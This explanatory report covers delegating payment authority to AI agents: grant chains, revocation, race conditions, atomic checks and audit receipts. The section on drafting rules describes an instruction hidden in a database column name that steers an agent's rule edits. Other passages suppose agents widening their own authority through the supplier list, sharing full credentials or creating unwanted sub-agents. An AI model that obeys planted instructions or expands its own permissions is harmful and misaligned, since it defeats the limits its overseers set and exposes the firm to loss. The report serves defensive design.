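The protocol may change. The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops sign-in standards, says Google has contributed AP2 to the alliance's work on purchases by agents, in a group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), the alliance's chief executive wrote that it is still unresolved who is really behind an agent's transaction and how to confirm it.

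### Giving a sub-agent part of the authority

The payments agent may need help with a backlog of small invoices from one supplier, Harlow Paper. In that case, it starts a sub-agent at 2 p.m. on 8 December, signs a grant for it, and attaches that grant to the finance manager's.

| | Manager's grant to the agent | Agent's grant to the sub-agent | What the sub-agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | $10,000 a day | $2,000 in total | Spend up to $2,000, if that much of the day's $10,000 is left |
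| Suppliers | All existing suppliers | Harlow Paper | Pay Harlow Paper, while it is still an existing supplier |
| Time | Until 28 February 2027 | From 2 to 3 p.m. today | Pay during that hour, unless someone withdraws either grant |
| Passing on | One level | Not allowed | Nothing further |

At 2:10 the sub-agent requests permission to pay a Harlow invoice for $2,500. The gateway checks every grant in the chain. The payment is within the manager's $10,000 limit but above the sub-agent's $2,000 limit, so the gateway rejects it. The sub-agent's limit has to apply to the total of its payments, because a $2,000 limit on each payment would let it split the invoice into two payments of $1,250.

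The sub-agent can return the invoice to the payments agent, which may pay it under its own grant. The firm could still make a bad $2,500 payment, but the agent the manager chose would have made the decision, and the log would record that.

Authority must never grow as it passes down the chain. If it could, an agent with a limit of $10,000 could create a sub-agent with a limit of $50,000 and have it make the payment. If the payments agent signs a grant for $50,000, the signature is genuine, but the gateway still applies the manager's $10,000 limit. If the sub-agent changes its own limit from $2,000 to $3,000, the payments agent's signature no longer matches the grant. Some researchers use tokens with this rule built in. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, cryptography prevents anyone who passes on such a token from expanding its permissions.

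Bucci and colleagues say that a delegate may pass on all the authority it has, but no more. They also warn against banning agents from passing on any authority, because agents that need help will then share their full credentials, which is much worse than passing on authority limited to $2,000.

The payments agent could create ten sub-agents with $2,000 each. Every grant would be smaller than the manager's $10,000 grant, but together they would total $20,000. The gateway must therefore count all their payments against the same $10,000. A sub-agent can also stay within every limit and still be one the manager never wanted. Bucci and colleagues call such a sub-agent a shadow delegate, and the manager can prevent one only if the grant specifies whether the agent may pass authority on.

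### Withdrawing a grant

Suppose the manager discovers a fraud at 2:20 and withdraws the payments agent's grant. The sub-agent's token doesn't expire until 3:00. If the gateway checks only that token, the sub-agent can keep making payments for another 40 minutes.

Jones and colleagues specify that an OAuth token exchange doesn't by default create a close link between the old token and the new one, so withdrawing the old one need not affect the new one. A company that wants that link has to build it. The gateway could check every grant in the chain before each payment, which is safest but makes each payment depend on more systems. Or the server could issue tokens that last only a minute, as in one of the standard's examples, so that a withdrawn permission soon expires.

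Neither method is perfect, because the manager's withdrawal and the sub-agent's request can arrive at almost the same moment, and the system has to handle one of them first. Bucci and colleagues consider this race unavoidable, so they ask that the system act on withdrawals promptly and check that the permission still stands before each action.

Withdrawing a permission is more complicated when two people have authorised the same sub-agent. VERA, one of the systems described in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, represents grants as links in a network and lets an agent keep its access as long as one independent route to that access remains valid. If a manager at the subsidiary has also authorised the Harlow sub-agent, the sub-agent could keep paying the subsidiary's invoices after losing permission to pay the firm's.

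Sometimes nobody withdraws a grant that should end. The sub-agent might clear the backlog by 2:15 and still have a valid token for another 45 minutes. The finance manager might fall seriously ill in January, leaving a grant that runs until the end of February. Bucci and colleagues argue that systems should check whether the person who gave a grant can still change or withdraw it, which current standards don't require. At the payments firm, the named deputy could take over, but only if someone tells the gateway that the manager is away.

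### Several hops back to a person

A single company can enforce these rules on its own gateway. Enforcing them is much harder when the finance manager works for one company, the payments agent runs at an accounting bureau, the sub-agent belongs to the vendor and the gateway belongs to a bank. Each organization may record delegation differently.

OAuth tokens can hold a chain of names, with each earlier agent inside the "act" field of the next. The bank would see that the sub-agent acts for the manager and got the task from the payments agent. But under Jones and colleagues' standard, the receiving service may consider only the current actor and the token's main fields when it decides on access, and earlier actors are "informational only". Even if the bank knew that the payments agent had been hacked, refusing the sub-agent because of that entry would violate the standard. The server that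 issues the tokens has to catch the problem earlier.

Otsuka and colleagues conclude that OAuth works well for one step of delegation, but that no deployed standard exists for verifying a chain of several steps. In the April proposal *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) similarly notes that the existing specifications are inconsistent in how they represent one party acting for another.

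Engineers are working on ways to tie a permission to the person who gave it, perhaps in too many places at once. Flanagan (2026) reported in October, in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, that the group responsible for OAuth was re-examining some of its old assumptions, partly because agents act with less human involvement. The proposals it was discussing were not yet standards. By December, two unrelated proposals shared the name AAuth, according to Flanagan (2026) in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*. One would extend OAuth, and the other has gone to a different organisation, the OpenID Foundation.

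Until the bank, the bureau and the vendor agree on a format, the firm can ask each of them to agree by contract to keep its part of the chain and produce it on request. This is urgent when sub-agents exist for only an hour. Bucci and colleagues point out that a sub-agent may shut down without leaving any record of the authority it acted under, and then nobody can reconstruct the chain.

### Liability firebreaks

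A complete record still doesn't settle who is responsible for a mistake in the middle of a chain of delegation. Suppose the finance manager tells the payments agent to clear the old Harlow invoices. The agent tells the sub-agent to pay everything outstanding, and the sub-agent pays a $1,800 invoice that the firm is disputing. Every payment was within its limits, but the payments agent changed the manager's instruction when passing it on.

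Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect this to happen often in long chains. They borrow the idea of a zone of indifference, the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without critical thought. A model that accepts any request its safety rules don't forbid has a very wide zone, so it may pass on a slightly wrong instruction without questioning it. The researchers want agents to challenge ambiguous requests or ask a person to confirm them.

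They also propose using contracts to set liability firebreaks in advance at points in a chain. At a firebreak, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and get new authority from the human principal.

If the firm put a firebreak between the payments agent and the sub-agent, it would know beforehand who is liable for the $1,800. But the agent has no money and can't be sued, so the company running it would have to accept the liability. The vendor might agree to this for sub-agents it supplies, and would then have a good reason to test them. It would probably refuse to cover agents from other companies, or charge heavily for it.

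If nobody accepts, the agent has to ask the manager, which brings back all the problems of human approval. With a firebreak at every step in the chain, the manager would get dozens of requests a day. The firm would do better to place a firebreak where control passes to another company, or just before the money is sent.

### Drafting the rules and issuing them

An agent that can't exceed its permissions might still be able to rewrite them. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, call this the authorship hazard. They study dataspaces, where companies share data under contracts that software enforces. Companies there have begun to use agents to draft rules that may then apply to agents.

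Under Lee and Lee's principle, an agent may draft a rule but never put it into force. When a human approves a draft, a separate approval service produces a signed record, and the publishing system accepts only such records. The agent can't create these records and has no access to the publishing system. The payments agent could therefore suggest a limit of $15,000 for the end of the month, but the gateway would keep enforcing the $10,000 limit until the manager signed a new grant.

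Tying a permission to the person who gave it doesn't stop an agent from influencing that person. Lee and Lee assume that an attacker may control what the agent writes, for instance by hiding an instruction in the name of a database column that the agent reads. They made 90 separate edits to a data-sharing agreement and tested each on 344,512 requests. Without a filter, 75 of the edits changed what the rules permitted or required.

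Six of the 90 edits changed only how the system classified a piece of data, for example whether it was sensitive, and not the text of the rules. All six changed who could get access, but a tool that compared the old and new rules passed them all. The payments firm has the same weakness. Its grant covers "existing suppliers", so an agent that can add a name to the supplier list can widen its own authority without changing the grant. Lee and Lee would send changes of classification to a human reviewer, as they would changes to the rules, but they have not yet built the register this requires. More simply, the firm can give the agent read-only access to the supplier list.

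### A valid signature from the wrong person

A valid signature proves only that someone used a particular secret key. If the finance manager keeps that key safe, the signature is good evidence that the manager gave the grant, but much weaker evidence that the manager understood it. A manager who signs a list of 340 supplier names without reading it produces the same signature as one who reads every name. Bucci and colleagues add that current systems record that someone consented but not why, so nobody can tell later whether a payment served the purpose the manager had in mind.

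A signature also doesn't prove that the signer was entitled to give the permission. The platform administrator has a key too, and could sign a grant of $50,000 a day that would pass every cryptographic check. Only step 7, where the gateway looks up who may give such grants, would stop it.

That step depends on a list of posts and limits that somebody has to maintain. If the administrator can edit the list, they can add their own name and then sign. The finance director should therefore sign each version of the list, and the gateway should reject any version without that signature. The director's authority comes from a board decision, recorded in minutes that the gateway can't read, so someone other than the administrator should compare the list with those minutes from time to time.

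## Checking authority at the moment of execution

A grant can be signed by the right person and still be out of date when the agent uses it. Suppose the finance manager signs a three-month grant on 1 December. By mid-January, earlier payments may have used up that day's limit, the manager may have moved to a post with no authority over suppliers, or the finance director may have withdrawn the permission. Someone may have changed the bank account on a payment after a reviewer approved it, or the firm's last check of the supplier against a sanctions list may be too old to rely on.

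An execution check tests one concrete action immediately before it takes effect. It can catch all of these changes, as long as nothing relevant changes again between the check and the action.

### The gap between check and use

Programmers have known for decades that the interval between checking permission and acting on it is dangerous. For example, an attacker can swap a file after a program checks that the user may open it, so the program opens the wrong one. AI agents tend to make the interval longer, because a language model may spend several seconds reasoning between steps. *Mind the Gap* (2025) was the first study devoted to the problem in such agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of security research on coding agents, counted only one more by July 2026. That second study found the flaw in ten open-source browser agents, which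 can act on a web page that has changed since they made their plan.

The payments firm has the same problem if it runs two copies of its agent to clear a backlog. Suppose both copies share the $10,000 daily limit, all of it is still unspent, and each sends the gateway a request to pay a $6,000 invoice at the same moment.

| Step | Payment A | Payment B | Money gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gateway reads today's total: $0 | | $0 |
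| 2 | | Gateway reads today's total: $0 | $0 |
| 3 | $6,000 is within $10,000, so A passes | | $0 |
| 4 | | $6,000 is within $10,000, so B passes | $0 |
| 5 | Gateway pays | | $6,000 |
| 6 | | Gateway pays | $12,000 |

Both checks gave the right answer for the total they read, but the firm still spent $2,000 more than the manager allowed. If the gateway records the total it calculated for each payment, $0 plus $6,000, the day's total will be recorded as $6,000 and the record won't show the overspending.

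*Global Coherence* (2026) uses nearly the same numbers, a budget of 10 and two spends of 6, to show that agents can't protect a shared budget if each one checks only its own spending. It describes two remedies. The firm could split the limit and give each copy $5,000, but then neither could pay a $6,000 invoice, even though the manager's limit would cover one. Alternatively, the firm could keep a single record of spending and check the total as each payment commits.

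With a single record, the gateway can use one instruction to tell its database to add $6,000 to today's total only if the result is no more than $10,000. The database finishes this instruction before it starts another that uses the same total. Payment A raises the total to $6,000. Payment B would raise it to $12,000, so the database rejects the instruction and the gateway doesn't pay. *Global Coherence* also recommends naming an owner for every limit that several agents share. That is good advice here because someone has to decide which supplier waits.

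### The theorem about atomic decisions

Computer scientists call a step atomic if nothing else can happen partway through it. In *Atomic Decision Boundaries*, Fernandez (2026) proved that a system can guarantee it will never carry out a forbidden action only if it decides and acts in one atomic step.

Let *s* be the state of the world and *a* an action, and let Adm(*s*, *a*) be true when the rules permit *a* in state *s*. For the payments agent,

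Adm(*s*, *a*) is true when spent(*s*) + amount(*a*) ≤ $10,000.

A split system decides in one step and acts in a later one. The theorem assumes that:

1. in at least one state, the rules permit some action and the system would allow it;
2. an outside event can lead to a state in which the rules forbid that action;
3. the system can't prevent, delay or reorder outside events, which may occur between the decision and the action;
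4. the check sees the state at the moment it runs and can't foresee later events.

Under these assumptions, every split system can carry out a forbidden action under some sequence of events, but an atomic system with the same rules and a correct check cannot.

In the bad sequence that the proof constructs, the system checks *a* in state *s* and records that it is allowed. An outside event then changes the state to *s\**, in which Adm(*s\**, *a*) is false, but the system still acts on its recorded decision. An atomic system can't do this, because it either acts before the event, when the rules permit the action, or checks after the event and blocks the action. The proof needs one action that satisfies both of the first two assumptions, but as written they could be true of different actions. In the example of the $6,000 payments, payment B is such an action, because payment A changes it from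 permitted to forbidden.

Checking again just before the payment shortens the gap but doesn't close it, because the new check and the payment are still separate steps. *Mind the Gap* describes a remedy that combines the checking tool and the acting tool into a single call. This also shortens the gap, by removing the time the model spends thinking between the check and the action, but the combined tool must still prevent changes while it runs.

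Locks and database transactions count as atomic if they cover both the decision and the action. The theorem is therefore close to a definition, since anything that closes the gap between the two qualifies as an atomic boundary. It is still useful for finding faults. Fernandez classifies several widely used permission systems as split, including Amazon's cloud access controls, because they decide whether an action is allowed but leave another program to act on that decision. Fernandez's own protocol is the only system in the comparison classified as fully atomic, but a firm could also put an ordinary permission system inside an atomic layer.

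The theorem shows that a failure is possible, not that it is common. If the agent made 20 payments at random times in an eight-hour day, two of them would fall within a second of each other about once every 76 working days, and the close timing would matter only when the limit was nearly spent. But agents often pay invoices in batches, and an attacker can send two requests together on purpose.

The problem remains when a person has to approve the payment. If a reviewer gets a request at noon and approves it at 4 p.m., the system has to compare it with the limit as it stands at 4 p.m., in the same step that releases the payment. Fernandez proves that a deferred decision keeps the guarantee only if that later step is atomic too.

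### One payment from request to receipt

The firm's database can't reach into a bank and move the money as part of its own instruction. The firm therefore has to take the amount out of the available limit before it contacts the bank. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, describe a 13-step protocol that works this way. All five of its authors are executives of ChainIT, the company that offers it. Applied to a $2,400 invoice on a day when the agent has already spent $7,000, its main steps are:

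1. **Fix the exact action.** Software writes out the payment in a standard form, including both accounts, the amount, the currency, the fees and an expiry time, and calculates a hash of it. If a fraudster later changes the supplier's account, the hash changes and any earlier approval no longer applies.
2. **Look up the authority.** The signed grant proves what the manager once allowed. A current company record shows whether the grant still stands and whether the manager still holds the post.
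3. **Reserve the capacity.** The system sets aside $2,400 in one atomic step, which leaves $600 for the rest of the day.
4. **Get any approval, then check again.** An approver confirms the payment with that exact hash, and the system repeats the earlier checks in case something changed while it waited.
5. **Issue a single-use permission.** It lasts for seconds or minutes and covers only this payment through this gateway.
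6. **Use it up.** The gateway recalculates the hash from the instruction it is about to send, confirms that the permission is unused, marks it as used and submits the payment.
7. **Write the receipt.** The system records the bank's response, reconciles it with the reservation and seals the record.

The second step can sometimes use a recent signed copy of the record instead of a live lookup. A copy may be enough for a small payment to a familiar supplier, but a new supplier or a changed bank account calls for a live lookup. Whoever decides how old the copy may be accepts the risk that someone has withdrawn the grant since the copy was signed.

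Single use matters because software often retries a request when it gets no answer, and a signature is just as valid the second time. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) found that the specification for Google's shopping mandates didn't require the receiving services to record that a mandate had been used. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis from August, requires each final mandate to authorise only one purchase.

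Retries also complicate the sixth step. Suppose the gateway sends the $2,400 and the connection fails before the bank replies. If the gateway sends it again, the firm may pay twice. If it releases the reservation, the agent may spend the same $2,400 on something else. Blackburn and colleagues require the gateway to check the original payment's status with the bank, using its reference, before sending anything new. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) keeps the reservation in place while the outcome is unknown and returns the money to the budget only on proof that the payment did not happen. If nobody can ever establish the outcome, the money never returns to the budget. The firm would then have only $600 to spend that day because of a payment that may never have left, so someone must be responsible for calling the bank.

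Under this sequence, the agent can propose a payment but can't release one. The protection depends on there being no other route to the bank, and on who can edit the record of reservations. A platform administrator who can reset today's total to zero still has more control over spending than the manager.

### Allowing, deferring and refusing

*From Intent to Execution Grant* sets out a stricter and simpler scheme in which each permission covers one fully specified action. In its example, a treasury department requests a transfer of up to 10,000 USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, to a named recipient. The agent turns this into a transfer of exactly 7,500. One policy sets a ceiling of 10,000, and another, which can add restrictions but not remove any, lowers it to 9,000. The system also requires valid evidence that the recipient is on an approved list, that the account has enough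 money and that the required people have approved. If any item is missing, expired, unknown or in conflict with another, the system blocks the transfer.

A permission starts as issued and can then become used, expired or withdrawn. These changes are permanent, so if the manager withdraws a permission just as the agent uses it, whichever change is recorded first takes effect.

The two schemes differ most when the answer isn't a plain yes. Blackburn and colleagues describe eight outcomes, which each organisation may change.

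| Situation | *Provable Authority* | Execution-grant profile |
|---|---|---|
| Every condition holds | Allow | Allow |
| The payment needs an extra safeguard | Allow with Controls: apply it, then evaluate again | Deny |
| A required approval is missing | Step-Up: get it, then evaluate again | Deny |
| The supplier's name resembles one on a sanctions list | Review or Hold while someone investigates | Deny |
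| The record is too old | Stale/Unknown: get a fresh one, or else hold, review or deny | Deny |
| The payment is outside the grant | Reject | Deny |
| The law forbids the payment | Prohibit | Deny |

Both schemes are equally strict at the moment of payment, because they release money only after a final "allow". The longer list makes it clearer to staff what to do next. With a bare refusal, staff can't distinguish a forgotten approval from a sanctioned supplier unless they read the attached reason, and the agent would have to submit a new request once the approval arrived. But somebody has to resolve a payment on hold. If the firm doesn't assign that job, the supplier will wait indefinitely even though nobody has refused the payment.

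Another drawback of the execution-grant profile for a busy firm is that the facts behind a decision must be the same when the agent uses the permission as when the decision was made. In the example, those facts include the account balance, so on a strict reading, a $50 payment in between would cancel a pending permission for $2,400 even though the account had plenty of money for both. A reservation avoids this by guaranteeing the $2,400 whatever else the agent pays.

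### What the tests covered

Blackburn and colleagues offer a design with worked examples but no test results. In one example, two $4,000 proposals arrive together when $5,000 of the month's capacity remains, so only one gets a reservation.

*From Intent to Execution Grant* tested a small prototype with simulated transfers. The prototype gave the expected answer in all 34 cases with fixed inputs and all 15 checks on how permissions are issued and used. In each of 100 further trials, it received 32 simultaneous requests to use the same permission, and exactly one succeeded. In 100 races between withdrawing a permission and using it, no transfer took place after a withdrawal. The prototype kept its records in one computer's memory and used a lock, so these results are little evidence of how a system that spans a firm and its bank would behave.

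In *Faramesh*, Fatmi (2026) tested a checking layer that permits, defers or denies each action, and denies or defers it if the check itself fails. On a single Apple computer, 64 parallel processes sent a million copies of the same request, and the action never happened twice. The layer also blocked 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly and 50,000 attempts to act under outdated rules.

| Work | Kind of result | Failures stopped | Delay added |
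|---|---|---|---|
| Fernandez | Proof | All forbidden actions, if the check is correct and atomic | None measured |
| Blackburn and colleagues | Design only | None tested | None measured |
| *From Intent to Execution Grant* | Simulation with a prototype | 3,100 attempts to reuse 100 permissions | No meaningful figure |
| Fatmi | Simulation with a prototype | Every duplicate among a million requests, and the bypass attempts | 2.24 ms typically; under 9.61 ms in 95% of cases |

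The million requests were identical, so the test doesn't cover two different $6,000 payments that compete for one limit. If two requests have the same meaning, Fatmi's layer treats them as one action. A firm that owes a supplier for two $500 bills would therefore have to include the invoice number in each request, or the second bill would go unpaid.

One of Fatmi's figures is also hard to reconcile with the others. By the paper's definition, 0.13% of attempts in the bypass test led to an action without a valid permission, but the table of attacks lists no successes. Fatmi attributes the 0.13% to requests deliberately injected in the test. Either those requests failed and shouldn't count as actions, or they succeeded and the layer didn't block everything.

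### What a receipt must contain

Each record in *Faramesh* includes a hash of the action, the version of the rules, a hash of the state, the decision and the time. It also includes a hash of the previous record, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. The records show what the software decided, but not who gave it the authority.

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes a fuller receipt. It identifies the grant and the exact version of the owner's rules, gives the result of each check, and carries signatures from both the agent and the service that ran the checks. An outsider with the receipt, the public keys and that version of the rules can rerun the decision and check whether the result is the same. Kaul, Lan and Gupta have not yet published test results for this design.

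For the payments firm, each entry should lead to somebody who had power over that part of the payment.

| Entry on the receipt | What it can reveal | Who may have to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grant, its version and who gave it | Whether the payment was within the permission | Finance manager |
| Version of the rules and who accepted them | A risky payment that the rules allowed | Finance director |
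| Supplier's bank account and who last changed it | A forged change of details | Clerk who checks new accounts |
| Total spent, as the gateway read it | A wrong or outdated total | Platform administrator |
| Version of the agent and the invoice it matched | A bad match after an update | Vendor |
| Any approval, with what the screen displayed | A warning that the reviewer saw or never got | Reviewer, or whoever designed the screen |
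| Permission used, bank's reference and final outcome | A duplicate or missing payment | Whoever reconciles the accounts |

The system should write receipts for refusals too, since a supplier who goes unpaid also deserves an explanation. If the bank later returns a payment, the system in Blackburn and colleagues' design adds a new linked record and leaves the old one unchanged. The firm also has to keep every old version of its rules, because nobody can rerun a past decision without them.

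Neither the vendor nor the administrator should have the only copy of the receipts, because each may have a reason to destroy it. The finance department could keep one copy in storage that allows additions but no changes, and send another to the firm's outside auditor. A chain of hashes reveals changed entries, but not payments that bypassed the check and left no receipt. To find those payments, someone has to compare the receipts with the bank statement and ask about any payment without a receipt.

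Outsiders should see less. A supplier needs to know that its payment is on hold, but US law bars the firm's bank from revealing that it has reported suspicious activity to the authorities. Blackburn and colleagues would tell the supplier only that the payment needs manual review. That protects the investigation but leaves an innocent supplier unable to answer the suspicion, so the firm should name a person the supplier can call.

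### Cost and delay

A two-millisecond delay is trivial for an invoice, and most of the wait will come from live lookups and human approvals. The delay matters more in fast markets. A single process in Fatmi's test handled 130 actions a second, while Knight Capital's faulty router made about 1,500 trades a second. A stock exchange would need something much faster, such as the simple threshold checks brokers already run.

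Reservations can also block work that would have fit within the budget, because the system must set aside the most an action could use. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of agents overrunning their budgets, includes an experiment in which three sub-agents share 60 units and each must reserve 31 before it starts. Only one can run at a time, even if each would use only 20.

A central record can also fail. If the gateway refuses every payment whenever it can't reach the record, a database failure on payday leaves staff unpaid. The firm needs a manual procedure for such days and a named person who can start it. Because that procedure bypasses the check, it should have its own limit and its own receipts.

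Fernandez accepts that split systems are legitimate where speed matters or a firm has set cautious limits. The payments firm could reasonably use the full sequence only for irreversible actions.

### Permitted actions with bad results

A check applies only the rules it receives. *Beyond Policy Engines* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an action that two sets of rules must both permit, where the first permits it and the second forbids it. If only the first set reaches the checking software, the software correctly applies that set and returns "allow", even though the action is unauthorised. At the payments firm, this could happen if finance's rules reached the gateway but the compliance department's didn't. Wang and colleagues propose setting the list of required rules independently of which rules are loaded, and refusing the action if any are missing. They acknowledge that this can't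 reveal a rule that nobody put on the list.

Their tests also show how hard it is to get such a check right. They ran 72 scenarios through two widely used rule-checking programs, and 111 of the 144 resulting records matched expectations. The check allowed the action in only six of those 111, so the tests mostly covered refusals. A later review found that the check could still allow a payment request after someone removed a required field identifying its target. A second program, written separately to verify the first, had the same defect, so the agreement between the two was weak evidence that the check worked.

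Even a complete set of written rules can leave out something the owner cares about. In an example from Kaul and colleagues, an agent may issue refunds up to a certain amount, but a refund within that limit might still need a manager's attention or the customer's consent. They add two checks to the ordinary permission, one against rules that the owner has written and signed, and one against the receiving website's description of what the action does and whether anyone can reverse it. The strictest result applies. These checks help only with concerns the owner thought to write down.

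A good forgery would pass every step. Blackburn and colleagues list deception of a properly authorised person among the risks their protocol doesn't remove. *From Intent to Execution Grant* says that evidence it classes as valid may still be false. If a criminal persuades the clerk to record a false bank account, the gateway will still confirm that the $6,000 is going to the account on file.

Payments that are each acceptable can also add up to harm. Suppose the agent pays every supplier on the day the invoice arrives, although most allow 30 days. Every payment is genuine, within the limit and has a receipt, but by the end of the month the firm can't pay its staff. The receipts would show that the administrator and the reviewer weren't at fault. The finance manager would still have to explain why the grant limited how much the agent could pay in a day but not how early it could pay.
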